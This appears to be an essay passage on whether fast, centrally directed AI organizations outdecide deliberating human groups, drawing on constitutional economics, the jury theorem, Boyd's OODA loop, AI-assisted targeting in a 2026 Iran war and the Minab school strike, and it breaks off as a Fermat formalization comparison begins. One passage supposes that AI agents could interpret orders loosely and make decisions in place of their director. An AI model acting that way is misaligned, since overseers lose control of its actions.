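# Decision speed: deliberating populations and centrally directed AI organizations

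## The claim that the faster decider wins, and what slows a group down

Decision speed is how quickly a person, an organization or a public can choose a course of action and carry it out. Kings and generals have usually been quicker than assemblies, and AI widens the gap much further. In a *centrally directed AI organization*, AI agents do most of the work and follow the instructions of one person or a small group, so the organization can decide and act in minutes or hours. A *deliberating population*, such as a town, a cooperative or an electorate, needs consultation, voting or consensus among its members to make joint decisions, which often takes weeks or months. The two can be compared by their *decision tempo*, the number of complete rounds of noticing, deciding, acting and seeing the result that each finishes in a given time.

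### The claim at its strongest

If two actors want incompatible things and one completes hundreds of decision rounds while the other completes one, the faster actor can use each round to fix mistakes from the one before. Each round also changes the situation, so the slower actor ends up voting on a state of affairs that no longer exists, and its decision is of little use even if its judgment is wiser. The OODA loop, John Boyd's model of conflict as repeated observing, orienting, deciding and acting, is an earlier military version of this idea. The idea is also related to first-mover advantage in business, a lasting benefit from acting before rivals do.

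The traditional reply was that a dictator could act quickly, but he didn't know most of what his subjects knew and had only so many competent people to carry out his orders. The modern version of the claim is that AI removes both limits.

In *What fully automated firms will look like* (2025), Dwarkesh Patel, who hosts an interview podcast, imagines Google with AI in every post. Its human chief executive, Sundar Pichai, cannot oversee 200,000 employees himself and works from filtered reports. How much an AI Sundar could oversee would depend on how many chips Google had to run it on. Copies of it could replace 30,000 middle managers, review every change to the code and conduct every negotiation, while a central "mega-Sundar" absorbed whatever the copies learned. Google could also copy its best engineers and whole teams that had worked well together. Nobody inside the firm would need persuading,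 because every copy would have the same goal. Patel puts his confidence that this roughly describes such firms at 25%, though he writes as if it were much higher.

Brynjolfsson and Hitzig (2025) make a more careful argument in the same direction in *AI's Use of Knowledge in Society*. The economist Friedrich Hayek argued in 1945 that no central planner could run an economy well, because the necessary knowledge is scattered among people on the spot, such as a shipper who knows of a half-empty truck. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig think AI weakens this argument because it turns local know-how into data that can be sent elsewhere and lets a headquarters process far more of that data.

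Their model has N local units, of which headquarters can keep track of K. Joint direction multiplies the return on a local manager's effort by λ, and α is the fraction of her return that a manager could still get without headquarters. If the managers are all alike, central ownership is sure to produce more when

λ > (N/K) × (1 + α(N + 1)/(N − 1)).

Suppose there are ten cafés whose managers could each get a fifth of their return alone. If headquarters can follow only five of the cafés, joint direction has to multiply returns by about 2.5 before centralization is sure to pay. If it can follow all ten, a factor of about 1.24 is enough. The cookie chain Mrs. Fields used a crude form of central direction in the 1980s, when a system at headquarters scheduled each shop's dough mixing and baking.

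If both arguments hold, the fast organization gives up nothing by deciding quickly. It has the crowd's knowledge and as many workers as it can pay for, and it can still decide in an hour.

### Where a group's time goes

*Decision time* is the time from noticing a situation to acting on it, including any consultation and voting. A group spends this time noticing, understanding, agreeing and acting, and only some of these steps take longer with more people.

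Larger groups tend to notice problems sooner, because any member may spot one, but the group as a whole has to wait until somebody puts the problem on an agenda. Ten thousand people can read a proposal in the same evening as ten, so the delay in understanding it comes from waiting for slow readers whose votes are required and from pooling what different members know. Reaching agreement is the step that grows most with size. If everyone deals with everyone else, n members need n(n − 1) links, as Brynjolfsson and Hitzig count them, against n links if each member deals only with a hub. For a hundred members that is 9,900 against 100. Having more people speeds up some actions, such as delivering leaflets, but not others, such as signing a treaty.

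A large electorate spends most of the weeks it takes to reach a decision on giving notice, arguing and amending proposals before anybody votes. Its size alone does not make it slow, because a country with enough counters can count millions of ballots overnight.

Teams of AI agents also lose time to coordination, so human vanity and private interest can't explain all of the delay in reaching agreement. In *Language Model Teams as Distributed Systems*, Mieczkowski, Collins and colleagues (2026) gave teams of one to five agents a set of twenty small programming jobs. The median speedup over a single agent was 1.36 when the experimenters assigned the jobs beforehand, but 0.88 when the agents had to divide the work themselves, so the typical self-organizing team was slower than one agent working alone. The self-organizing agents overwrote each other's files, started jobs before the work they depended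 on was done, and spent whole rounds sending messages without finishing anything. Their one advantage was that a quick agent could pick up work that a slow one had left, whereas teams with fixed assignments had to wait for their slowest member.

A group can therefore get faster by letting someone else assign the work, even if no one in it thinks faster. This raises the question of why human groups don't do it more often.

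### Why people put up with the delay

In *A Generalized Economic Theory of Constitutions*, a chapter of *The Calculus of Consent*, Buchanan and Tullock (1962) ask what decision rule a self-interested person would choose before she knows which side of future votes she will be on. She faces two kinds of costs. *External costs* are the harm that other people's decisions do to her. They fall as the rule requires more people to agree, and reach zero at unanimity, because she can then veto anything that hurts her. *Decision costs* are the time and effort of reaching agreement, and they rise with the number of people who must agree. She picks the rule that minimizes the sum of the two.

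Decision costs rise slowly at first as more votes are required, then very steeply near unanimity. If any 51 votes out of 101 will do, a member who demands a large favour for his vote will fail, because the others can turn to someone else. Under unanimity nobody is replaceable, so each member can hold out for the whole gain from the deal, and the most stubborn do best. Buchanan and Tullock thought that in a group of any size this could make agreement almost impossible. Their later chapter, *The Costs of Decision-Making*, points out that an assembly of 101 that needs any 51 votes can agree more easily than a committee of 51 that must be unanimous, although both need 51 people to say yes. It gives the example of towns where a fifth of the neighbouring owners can block an exception to the zoning rules. Getting 80% of the neighbours to agree is much easier than getting all of them.

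*The Costs of Decision-Making* concedes that dictatorship is the most efficient rule if only decision costs count. A sensible person still wouldn't choose it, because the dictator might harm her. Someone who expects to be the dictator doesn't have that worry, and whoever directs an AI organization whose actions affect others is in roughly the same position. The right amount of delay also depends on what is being decided. Buchanan and Tullock expect people to want something close to unanimity where a group could confiscate their property, and to accept much less agreement on matters like fire hazards and mosquitoes. They see nothing special about simple majority.

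A comparison that counts only hours therefore covers just one of the two curves. But the theory also has a gap on speed, because its decision costs measure effort rather than calendar time, and the two can differ widely. A referendum may take only an hour of each voter's time and still take three months to complete.

### Deciding, then waiting for the world

How much a slow decision matters depends on how quickly the world answers. *Feedback time* is the time the world takes to show what an action did, and it limits fast and slow deciders alike. In the simplest model,

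one cycle = decision time + feedback time.

If the AI organization takes 1 hour to decide and the group takes 30 days, the organization decides 720 times as fast. The table shows how many cycles each would complete in a year.

| Feedback time | AI organization | Group | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 minute | about 8,600 | 12 | about 700 |
| 1 day | 350 | 12 | 30 |
| 1 week | 52 | 10 | 5 |
| 30 days | 12 | 6 | 2 |
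| 60 days | 6 | 4 | 1.5 |

A software test or a price on an electronic exchange can give feedback within a minute, while a new product, a drug or a change in the tax code takes at least months. A faster decider therefore has a large advantage over a slower one when feedback is quick, but little advantage over the same rival when it takes months.

This is an instance of Amdahl's law, a rule from computing about dividing work among processors, which Mieczkowski and colleagues use to predict how much a team of agents can gain. If a share p of a process runs s times faster and the rest is unchanged, the whole process runs 1/((1 − p) + p/s) times faster. With 60-day feedback, deciding takes up a third of the group's 90-day cycle. Making that third 720 times faster makes the whole cycle about 1.5 times faster, and so does making it instant. An AI organization that cut its decision time from an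 hour to a second would therefore gain nothing noticeable.

One way around slow feedback is to simulate the results. Patel imagines mega-Sundar evaluating a thousand alternative strategies in five minutes of datacenter time. This shortens the wait from months to minutes only if the simulation is accurate. Following the writer Gwern Branwen, Patel says that internal planning needs a slower outer check, which in a market is profit and loss, and that a firm that grows too large risks drifting away from it. This is a large concession, because it means that even the firm he imagines cannot learn whether it is right any faster than its customers can tell it.

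The other way is to try many things at once. An organization with enough agents can start fifty trials on the same day and read all the results two months later. If the trials don't interfere with each other, the organization learns more per cycle because it is big, but it doesn't complete any more cycles.

### The response window

Slowness makes the group lose only when its reply arrives after the *response window*, the time within which a reply can still change the outcome. Even a ratio of 700 therefore does not determine who gets their way.

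Suppose an AI organization does something on day 0 that the 30-day group would want to stop, and the group notices at once. If the group can still stop it on day 90, being 720 times slower at deciding matters here only because of the harm that builds up in the meantime. If the last useful day is day 7, the group decides too late. Cutting its decision time from 30 days to 10 would not help, but cutting it to 6 would let the group act in time. Late notice also shortens the time available, so a group that first hears of the move on day 5 has two days left.

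Speed still matters because a fast actor can use its extra decision cycles to close the window in which the group can affect the outcome. It can spend the money, sign contracts with outsiders, or destroy something irreplaceable. The group's best defence is often to fix the length of the window in advance with a *notice period*, a compulsory wait between proposing or approving an action and carrying it out. If the wait is 45 days and the rule holds, a group that needs 30 days to decide can respond in time, however fast its opponent is. Alternatively, the group can shorten its own decision time, for instance with *AI delegates*, agents that each speak, vote, bargain or buy for one person.

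### What a slow vote can buy

A group that takes longer to decide may get better answers as well as protection. The classic argument for this is the jury theorem, which the Marquis de Condorcet published in 1785. It applies to a question with two possible answers, one of them correct. If each of n voters (n odd) is right with probability p, greater than one half, and their errors are independent, then the probability that the majority is right rises with n and approaches certainty.

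With voters who are each right 60% of the time, a majority vote among 11 is right about 75% of the time, and among 101 about 98%. The theorem is just as strong in reverse, so if each voter is right only 40% of the time, a majority vote among 101 is right about 2% of the time.

Whether 98% accuracy is worth a month's wait again depends on feedback. If feedback comes within a minute and mistakes are easy to undo, a lone decider that is right 60% of the time and takes an hour easily beats the group of 101 that takes 30 days. If its first answer fails, it switches to the other and has the right one in just over two hours. If feedback takes 60 days, the lone decider has a 40% chance of keeping the wrong answer for two months, while the group has very probably chosen the right one by day 30. If a mistake can't be undone, only the accuracy of the first choice matters.

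The problem is the independence assumption. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) points out that a secret ballot stops votes from influencing one another but does not make them statistically independent. Voters read the same reports, share a language and its assumptions, and hear the same lying witness, so when one is wrong, the others are more likely to be wrong too. Treating the shared evidence as given restores independence, but when that evidence misleads, each voter is more likely to be wrong than right, and the competence assumption fails instead. Dietrich and Spiekermann (2012) prove a version with premises they consider defensible and a more modest conclusion, that large crowds are fallible but better than small groups.

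An AI organization can poll a hundred models in a second, but so far this has worked badly as a way to get a large group's accuracy without the wait. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) had nine models from seven developers' families label how pairs of sentences relate, and compared their answers with the majority view of 100 human annotators. By a standard formula, k correlated votes are worth k/(1 + (k − 1)φ) independent ones, where φ is the average correlation between the voters' errors. On Kohli's main dataset φ was 0.39, so the nine models were worth about 2.2 independent votes, and no number of similar models could be worth more than about 2.6. The panel was right on 72% of items, while independent voters who were individually as accurate as these models would have been right on about 94%. Even when all nine models agreed, they were wrong 9% of the time.

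These models were from 2024 and 2025. Better models make fewer mistakes, but they may still share the ones that remain. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that a majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%, because the models that missed a question chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time. At least one model had the right answer on 98.4% of the questions, but the vote did not always select it. *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents* (2026) gives the general result that when errors are positively correlated in this way, some error remains however large the committee grows.

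People do better, but their votes are still far from independent. Kohli estimates that panels of ten human annotators were equivalent to between 4.0 and 5.8 independent voters, which implies a correlation of roughly 0.1. By the same formula, 101 voters with that correlation are equivalent to about nine independent ones. If each of those nine is right 60% of the time, their majority is right about 73% of the time, compared with 98% for 101 independent voters. The conversion is rough, and labelling sentences is very different from politics, but I expect the textbook figure of 98% to be an upper limit for any real electorate.

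The theorem shows only the benefit of pooling judgments, which takes an afternoon. The other 29 days improve the answer only if people spend them learning something, preferably from different sources. The theorem also applies only to questions with a correct answer. Where the members want different things, the delay gives them the protection that Buchanan and Tullock described.

### Telling speed from size, intelligence and unity

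Much of what people credit to the speed of AI organizations comes from other advantages. In Patel's list, copying engineers gives the firm size, copying the best ones gives it intelligence, and having every copy pursue one plan gives it unity of purpose. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig's argument also rests on coordination and on how much information a headquarters can take in. Where they discuss reaction time directly, it mostly favours local deciders. Trading programs sit next to the exchange because milliseconds matter, and local managers may do better in turbulent periods because they can respond to what they see around them.

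*Agensh* (2026) describes a system for running very large teams of agents and shows the effect of size on its own. On a programming task based on the document converter pandoc, going from 1 agent to 1,024 raised the share of tests passed from 34% to 55%, a real but modest gain for a thousand times as many agents.

A larger group can work faster when the task can be divided. Zarov, Course and colleagues (2026), in *Avalon-M1*, trained a model to work as a small company, with a chief executive agent and up to eight specialists. Across 12 benchmarks, these companies reached about the same average scores as a single agent producing the same amount of text, in about a third of the estimated time. They did not help on coding benchmarks. On a set of long tasks, they started out behind because they spent time hiring and planning, and the smaller companies overtook the single agent only after about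 0.4 hours. So an AI organization also takes time to decide, and it takes longer when it has more organizing to do.

A group can also be intelligent without being unified. *Organizing Intelligence* (Imas, Koh and Legg, 2026) separates *competence*, how good a firm's members are at their tasks, from *coordination*, how well they work together as the firm grows. In the paper's worked example, output per worker peaks at a firm size of 1.75/(1 − c) − 1, where c is the average coordination score. The best size is 6 workers at c = 0.75 and between 16 and 17 at c = 0.9. When c is 1 or above, a larger firm always produces more per worker. Competence does not appear in the formula, so more competent workers raise output at any firm size but don't change which size is best.

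Patel assumes that AI firms will overcome this problem, with almost no miscommunication between copies. Imas and colleagues treat it as an open question and describe current models as still fairly poor at coordinating. The most negative evidence comes from *Silo-Bench* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2026), which split the data for a problem among several agents and let them communicate. For one of the models tested, even two agents had a success rate 15–49% lower than that of a single agent with all the data. With fifty agents on the harder problems, the success rate was 80–100% lower. The agents sent each other plenty of information but failed to combine it. These were open models from 2025 with no special training for teamwork, and the results of Zarov and colleagues suggest that such training helps, so these figures will become outdated. They still show that identical copies of a model don't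 automatically combine the information each one holds.

A thought experiment helps to separate the four. Suppose mega-Sundar had to wait thirty days before every decision. The firm would still have its million engineers, its best people in every post and its single plan, and it would probably still beat most human companies at most things. Those wins would not come from speed. A simple trading program, by contrast, wins through speed. It has no staff and no great intelligence, but it can take a price that is available for only a fraction of a second, before any committee could meet.

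## Boyd's OODA loop: fighter combat, France in 1940 and AI-assisted targeting

People who argue that the faster decider wins usually cite John Boyd, a US Air Force colonel who began as a fighter pilot. Boyd flew F-86 Sabres near the end of the Korean War and later taught air combat. In the 1960s he and the mathematician Thomas Christie worked out how to compare fighters by their *specific excess power*,

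P = V(T − D)/W,

where V is the aircraft's speed, T its thrust, D the drag on it and W its weight. The higher P is at a given speed and height, the faster the aircraft can climb or accelerate.

This measure didn't explain what had happened in Korea. The Soviet-built MiG-15 climbed faster and flew higher than the F-86 Sabre, yet the US Air Force claimed about ten MiGs shot down for every Sabre lost. Boyd attributed this to the Sabre's bubble canopy, which gave the pilot a better view, and its hydraulic controls, which let him switch from one manoeuvre to the next more quickly. A MiG pilot might do better in any single climb or turn, but he lost time at each change. Boyd called quick changes of manoeuvre "fast transients", and in 1976, soon after he retired, he proposed that they mattered in conflict generally.

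He spent most of the next two decades turning that idea into a theory of war. He published very little and explained his ideas in very long briefings (Price, 2023, *Colonel John Boyd's Thoughts on Disruption*). For the best-known briefing, *Patterns of Conflict*, Boyd searched military history for commanders who had won by making enemy forces collapse instead of destroying them piece by piece.

### Getting inside the loop

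A pilot *observes* an aircraft below him. He *orients* himself by recognizing it as a MiG and working out what its pilot can see and do. He *decides* to dive behind it and *acts*. Then he watches how the MiG responds, and the loop starts again. An army does the same with scouts, staff officers, orders and troops.

Getting inside an opponent's loop means changing the situation before he has finished responding to it. Suppose the Sabre pilot needs 4 seconds for a loop and the MiG pilot needs 10. The Sabre breaks left at second 0, and the MiG pilot's response takes effect at second 10. By then the Sabre has changed course twice more, so the MiG pilot is responding to an attack that is already over. He sees his move fail but can't easily tell whether it was a bad move or a good one made too late, so he may give up a sound tactic.

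A pilot who replies late doesn't necessarily fall further behind, though. If the loops stay at 4 and 10 seconds, every reply is 2.5 moves out of date. For errors to accumulate, each failure has to make the next reply slower or worse. If each failed reply adds a fifth to the MiG pilot's next loop, for example, his loops take 10, 12, 14.4 and 17.3 seconds, and his fourth reply is more than four moves out of date.

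A slide from Boyd's 1987 briefing *Organic Design for Command and Control* lists the states he wanted to produce in an enemy, from uncertainty and doubt through mistrust, confusion, disorder and fear to panic and chaos. Price argues that Boyd chose the order deliberately. On Price's reading, each state is harder to recover from than the one before and tends to lead to the next, and even mild doubt makes people slower to understand events.

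Boyd also advised attacking the connections between the parts of an enemy's organization, including bonds of trust, so that they stopped cooperating. A deliberating population is especially vulnerable to this, because an opponent who gets its members to distrust one another also slows all their later decisions.

Deciding faster helps only if the fast side's moves change something that the slow side has to deal with. A Sabre pilot who completes ten OODA loops gains nothing if the MiG pilot can ignore his moves and fly home.

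### Why orientation matters more than speed

The Dutch air force officer Frans Osinga studied Boyd's briefings and their intellectual sources for his doctoral thesis. In *Science, Strategy and War*, Osinga (2005) interprets Boyd's theory as a contest over who can keep learning and adapting while preventing the other side from doing so. He rejects the popular version, in which whoever goes round the loop faster wins. Price quotes his aim of "dispelling the notion" that faster command and control is the essence of Boyd's idea.

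Orientation, the picture of the world that guides a person's choices, is the most important step. Boyd thought it was made up of genetic heritage, cultural traditions, previous experience, new information, and the work of analysing and combining them. In his full diagram, orientation affects every other step. It determines what people look for and how they interpret what they find. It can also lead straight to action, as when an experienced pilot reacts without stopping to choose. Much of an expert's speed therefore comes from already having a good picture.

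Boyd treated a decision as a hypothesis and an action as a test of it. If the decision-maker's picture of the situation is wrong and nobody corrects it, the next loop repeats the mistake. *The OODA Loop and the Half-Beat*, a Strategy Bridge article by the Canadian officer Alastair Luft, argues that speed with a flawed orientation only brings the wrong decision sooner. Luft thinks timing matters more than speed. A boxer is easiest to catch off balance between the first and second punches of a combination, so a slower opponent who waits for that moment can win.

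A slow side can also win by refusing to fight at its enemy's pace. Price gives the example of insurgents who act rarely, choose their own moments and outlast a much quicker army. They don't need quick victories, so they can succeed even if they complete far fewer loops than the army.

### France in 1940

Boyd's favourite example was Germany's defeat of France. The Allies had more tanks than the Germans, and many French tanks had thicker armour. On 10 May 1940 one German army group attacked the Netherlands and Belgium, where the Allies expected the main attack and sent their best troops. Most of the German tanks went through the wooded Ardennes hills towards the river Meuse at Sedan.

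French commanders expected the Germans to spend days at the Meuse bringing up artillery. General Heinz Guderian used bombers instead, and his infantry crossed on 13 May. That evening a false report of German tanks near the village of Bulson set off a panic among French gunners and infantry, although no German tank had yet crossed. French reserves were already moving up for a counter-attack, but the general in charge waited for orders, and they didn't attack until the next morning. By then German tanks were crossing a new bridge, and the French met them south of the river, where they would have faced only infantry the evening before.

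The French high command was late in the same way. Its commander-in-chief, Maurice Gamelin, proposed a counter-attack against the German corridor on 19 May, and the government dismissed him that day. His successor, Maxime Weygand, suspended the plan while he assessed the situation in person, and issued his own plan on 22 May. Guderian had already reached the Channel coast on 20 May and cut off the Allied armies in Belgium. France signed an armistice on 22 June.

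All this fits Boyd's theory well, but the slower army, the French, controlled its subordinates more tightly. French doctrine called for a "methodical battle", in which senior commanders set the timetable and junior ones waited for permission before each new step. Gamelin's headquarters near Paris had no radio, and another general's headquarters stood between him and the armies at the front. German doctrine was to give officers a goal and largely let them decide how to reach it. Guderian travelled close behind his leading troops in a vehicle with radios.

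The German high command usually slowed the advance when it intervened. On 17 May Guderian's superiors ordered him to halt because they feared for his flanks. He offered to resign, got permission for a "reconnaissance in force", and used it to keep advancing. A week later General Gerd von Rundstedt and Hitler stopped the tanks short of Dunkirk for about two days, which helped the Allies evacuate some 338,000 men by sea. The high command's main contribution was the plan, which gave every unit the same aim.

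Boyd concluded that commanders should delegate. Greenwood and Hoffman write in *Evolving the OODA Loop for Strategy* that his ideas underpin the US Army's doctrine of *mission command*, which delegates decisions to lower ranks so that units don't lose time asking superiors. They add that Boyd preferred the word "monitoring" to "control", because he thought control stopped people from learning and adapting.

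Boyd is therefore a poor authority for the view that an organization is fast because one person decides everything. A defender of central direction could answer that an AI organization would combine a single aim with local decisions, as the Germans did. In the AI-run Google that Dwarkesh Patel imagines, copies of one model would understand the plan without the years of shared training that German officers needed. This answer is reasonable, but the copies would also share the model's blind spots, and a shared mistake in orientation is the kind that Boyd worried about most. A director who delegates also gives up some control. Guderian kept advancing by interpreting an order loosely, and if AI agents did the same, they would be making the decisions instead of the director.

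The French lost a night at Sedan because officers were waiting for other officers. Parliament and the voters had no part in the delay, so France's defeat doesn't show that democracies are too slow to fight. A population that needs a month to agree on its aims can still act within an hour if the people it appoints don't have to consult it again.

### Objections to Boyd

Later researchers compared American claims from Korea with other records and put the kill ratio far below ten to one, in some estimates below two to one. Many American pilots were also veterans of the Second World War, while many of their Chinese and North Korean opponents had little experience. The canopy and the controls therefore explain only part of a much smaller advantage. Boyd's argument about late replies stands without the Korean case that inspired it, but that case was the closest he came to having numerical evidence.

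Other critics object to Boyd's use of history. Greenwood and Hoffman mention one who called him a "blind strategist", accused him of a fraudulent reading of the past and blamed his followers for American failures in Iraq and Afghanistan. They dismiss this as facile and exaggerated, but accept that he was no professional historian and that his choice of cases showed some bias. France in 1940 illustrates the problem. The Allies had sent a reserve army to the Netherlands that could otherwise have been behind Sedan, and Guderian's speed might have achieved much less against it. An account that stops in June 1940 also makes speed look much better, because it leaves out the 1941 invasion of the Soviet Union, in which the German army used similar methods and surrounded enormous Soviet forces within weeks but went on to lose the war.

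The OODA loop is also harder to apply to governments than to pilots, because a dogfight lasts minutes and each pilot decides alone, while strategy takes months and involves many people. Greenwood and Hoffman admire Boyd but largely accept this objection. They think strategy depends less on quick decisions than on finding the right problem and talking it through, and they propose four steps in place of Boyd's: discovery, design, decision, and dissemination with monitoring. One of their examples is War Plan Orange, the American plan for defeating Japan, which took 35 years to develop. By their standard, a group that spends weeks arguing about what the problem is may be using its time well.

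Cases where speed made things worse are harder for Boyd's defenders to answer. Luft cites the German invasion plan of 1914, which was built for speed and couldn't adapt when events went differently. His other case is General Douglas MacArthur's rush into North Korea in 1950, which brought China into the war and led to a string of defeats. Boyd's defenders would say that both commanders had a bad orientation, so the full theory already explains both failures. But that defence makes the theory very hard to test, because almost any outcome fits the claim that the winner is whoever understood the situation better and adapted to it.

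*Automating the OODA loop in the age of intelligent machines* (Johnson, 2022) describes a similar dispute. Critics say the loop can't be proved wrong, and supporters reply that Boyd meant it as a helpful analogy, not a tested model. If the supporters are right, the loop is not evidence that the faster side will win. The popular version, that the faster side wins, is easy to test and often false.

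### Automating the loop

Some military writers expect AI to make the loop too fast for people to take part in. In *Will AI-Driven “Super-OODA Loops” Revolutionise Military Strategy and Operations?* (2025), a commentary from RSIS, a school of international studies in Singapore, Michael Raska writes that AI in Ukraine can search drone footage in seconds where a person might need hours. Over the next two decades he expects "super OODA loops", in which machines observe, interpret, choose and fire under rules people have set beforehand. His clearest example is intercepting hypersonic missiles, where a human decision would come too late. He also asks who would be responsible for a wrongly chosen target, and what would happen if an enemy fed the system false data.

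Johnson argues that this kind of automation makes human judgement more important. He thinks AI works best when the information is good and the judgement is fairly predictable. Both are rare in war, because the enemy reacts and tries to deceive. He also doubts that armies can keep AI confined to small tactical decisions. A machine's prediction shapes what the person deciding sees, so it becomes hard to separate the prediction from the decision. A minor tactical choice can then have strategic effects that no one at the top intended.

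Part of Johnson's argument is out of date. He was writing in 2022 about systems that found patterns in old data, and he concluded that machines couldn't reliably help people understand a strategic situation at all. By 2026 the US military was using a large language model to help choose targets, and current models can reason about situations that are new to them. His point about the boundary between prediction and decision has held up better, because it doesn't depend on AI reasoning badly, and people are, if anything, more likely to defer to a system that is usually right.

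White (2026), who helps run a strategy centre at the US Army War College, thinks the loop is already becoming a straight line from prediction to action. First, software merges observing and orienting, as when an F-35 fighter combines its sensor data into one picture on the pilot's visor. Next, software forecasts what the enemy will do. Finally, the system acts by itself once its confidence in a prediction passes a threshold. The Phalanx gun on warships and Israel's Iron Dome already fire at incoming weapons in roughly this way. People still make a choice, but they do so beforehand by setting the conditions for firing.

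This arrangement lets people who decide slowly control a fast machine. A committee could spend a month setting the conditions, and the gun would still fire in time. White wants commanders to require near-certainty in an unclear crisis and accept less when defending against an attack already under way. He also wants restraint to be the default when the system's confidence is low, teams to try to fool the system, and staff to carry out random checks by reconstructing the reasoning behind a machine-made plan.

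These safeguards work only for situations that somebody foresaw. White warns that an enemy could plant false signals to trigger an action, and that two automated forces could set each other off before their leaders knew a crisis had begun. A reader's comment below the article raises the more basic objection that a confidence score depends on labels and assumptions people chose months or years earlier, so a system can give a high score based on conditions that have since changed.

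### A thousand targets in a day

The war that the United States and Israel began against Iran on 28 February 2026 was a large test of using AI to speed up military operations. American forces used the Maven Smart System, Palantir software that combines many sources of intelligence. Senior officials cited in Klare's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (2026) said that Maven identified priority targets and helped choose the weapons to use on them. The system included Anthropic's Claude model. The Washington Institute's *AI Accelerated U.S. Operations in Iran*, by the Air Force officer Patricia Brennan, reports more than 1,000 targets struck in the first 24 hours and more than 13,000 in 38 days. Admiral Brad Cooper, the American commander in the region, said that AI had cut some processes from hours or days to seconds.

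The clearest gain Brennan describes was in defense, where AI cut the time needed to warn aircrews of threats from 20 or 30 minutes to two or three seconds. A pilot may have only minutes to avoid a missile, so the faster warning can save an aircraft when the slower one would arrive too late.

The effect on the war as a whole is much less clear. The first day's strikes killed Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei. On the popular reading of Boyd, such a fast and large blow should have left the government unable to respond. O'Connor (2026), in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*, reports that Khamenei's son took over and that Iran was still attacking American forces and oil tankers nearly nine months later. Cooper says the United States met its military objectives in under forty days by weakening Iran's ability to threaten its neighbours and American interests. But by July he was reportedly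 telling Washington that his forces had mostly run out of designated targets.

Steven Feldstein, a former State Department official, told O'Connor that leaders had confused speed and scale with victory. The cycle model offers an explanation for this confusion. A drone can show within hours whether a bomb hit a building, but it takes months to learn whether the bombing has changed what Iran's government will do. Despite the 13,000 strikes, leaders therefore completed very few rounds of the loop that mattered for winning the war, while Iran, like Price's insurgents, mostly needed to hold out.

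### The school at Minab

On the first day, American missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in the southern city of Minab. O'Connor puts the toll at 156 civilians, 120 of them children. Other counts range from 150 to 182, the figure Iranian state media reported. The school stood beside an Iranian Revolutionary Guards base. Two officials told The Intercept (2026) in March that the military had preliminarily found the United States responsible. One said the military had mistaken the school for part of the base and used long-outdated coordinates from another defence agency.

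In September the American press published a fuller account of the investigation, which the Chinese state broadcaster CCTV summarized in *五角大楼调查人员：美一系列失误致伊朗小学遭袭* (2026). Commercial satellite images from 2018 already showed brightly coloured walls and a football pitch. An American analyst noticed and recorded the changes in 2019, but in a system not connected to the main military intelligence database. Some staff at Central Command, which ran the operation, relied too heavily on Maven and expected it to flag old or inconsistent information. Palantir's spokesperson replied that the company was not responsible for the underlying data or for spotting gaps in the intelligence. *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026), a partisan newsletter's summary of Bloomberg's investigation, adds staffing cuts to the causes. Its headline goes further than the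 findings it describes, in which AI is one of several causes.

In *The Latest Chapter In American Military Muddling*, veteran defence analyst Arquilla (2026) blames an obsession with tempo and says that nobody took the time to check the old data against recent satellite images. He estimates that American forces hit about 500 targets a day in the opening weeks, which is just under three minutes per target. Noah Sylvia of the British think tank RUSI told The National (2026) that the faster tempo also pressured commanders to produce targets more quickly.

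Arquilla's three minutes is an average over the whole force, though. Different teams can review different targets at the same time, and they can start long before the war. Former military leaders told Semafor (*Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*) that a fixed site like the Minab base would probably have come from a list the military had built over decades, with lawyers checking it. People would have reviewed the targets again in the day or two before the strike. Bloomberg reported that Maven recommended the site, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). Both accounts could be true if Maven drew on the old list.

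The military had about seven years to act on the analyst's note, so a slower first day would have saved the school only if somebody had used the extra time to look at newer pictures. Similar mistakes happened before Maven had this role. Crootof (2026), in *Blame the Pentagon, Not AI, for Preventable Targeting Mistakes*, cites a 2015 strike on a medical facility in Afghanistan that killed at least 42 people, and another strike in 2021 that killed ten civilians. In Boyd's terms, the main failure at Minab was in orientation. The military's information about the site was years out of date, and the people relying on it thought a machine was checking it.

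Speed did make it harder to learn from the mistake in time. Suppose one target in 500 on a list is really something else. At 1,000 strikes a day, a force will hit about two of these on the first day. At 50 a day, it will hit the first after about ten days and have time to recheck the rest of the list before it reaches the next. A week after the Minab strike, evidence was beginning to emerge that outdated intelligence was partly responsible, according to a report carried by the Californian station KEYT. At the campaign's average pace, American forces would have struck about 2,400 targets in that week. Arquilla writes that air strikes hit nearly two dozen more schools and ten hospitals over the following weeks, though he doesn't trace those strikes to old data.

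Larry Lewis, who has advised the American government on reducing civilian harm, told O'Connor that the biggest risk is that nobody checks the results afterwards. In another case, involving a deadly American strike in 2024, the military told Airwars, a group that monitors civilian casualties, that it couldn't identify which of its strikes had relied on machine learning. Without a record of those strikes, the military can't find out whether the software makes mistakes more or less common.

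The official account of the Minab strike has taken far longer than the campaign did. KEYT reported that investigators gave their findings to Central Command in April, and that an official blamed the later delay on the need to look into failures going back years. In July, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike* (Stewart and Ali, 2026) reported that members of Congress were calling for publication. In October, *Hegseth Buries the Minab School Report Until After the Midterms* (Crust News, 2026) relayed Bloomberg's reporting that advisers to Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth had told staff to hold the report until after the 3 November elections. The Pentagon had still not released it on 26 November, 271 days after the strike.

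## Fermat's Last Theorem: a community project and an AI team formalize the same result

Some of the staff who chose targets in Iran expected software to flag outdated information, but it didn't. In mathematics, software can check every step of an argument. In 2026, a community of mathematicians and a team of AI agents were both using the same program to check proofs of Fermat's Last Theorem. Their work is the closest available comparison between a consultative group and a centrally directed AI team.

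Fermat's Last Theorem states that no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is greater than 2. Pierre de Fermat wrote it in the margin of a book around 1637, and Andrew Wiles published the first correct proof in 1995. Number theorists have no serious doubts about that proof. Both projects set out to *formalize* the proof, which means rewriting it so that a computer can check it.

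A proof written for people skips steps that an expert can fill in and cites earlier papers instead of repeating them. A formal proof has to contain every step. Mathematicians write it in a language such as Lean, which has the axioms of mathematics and the rules of logic built in, and Lean's kernel then checks the proof. An author can type "sorry" in place of a missing step, which lets the file run but marks the proof as incomplete. Finished results can go into Mathlib, a shared library that later proofs build on.

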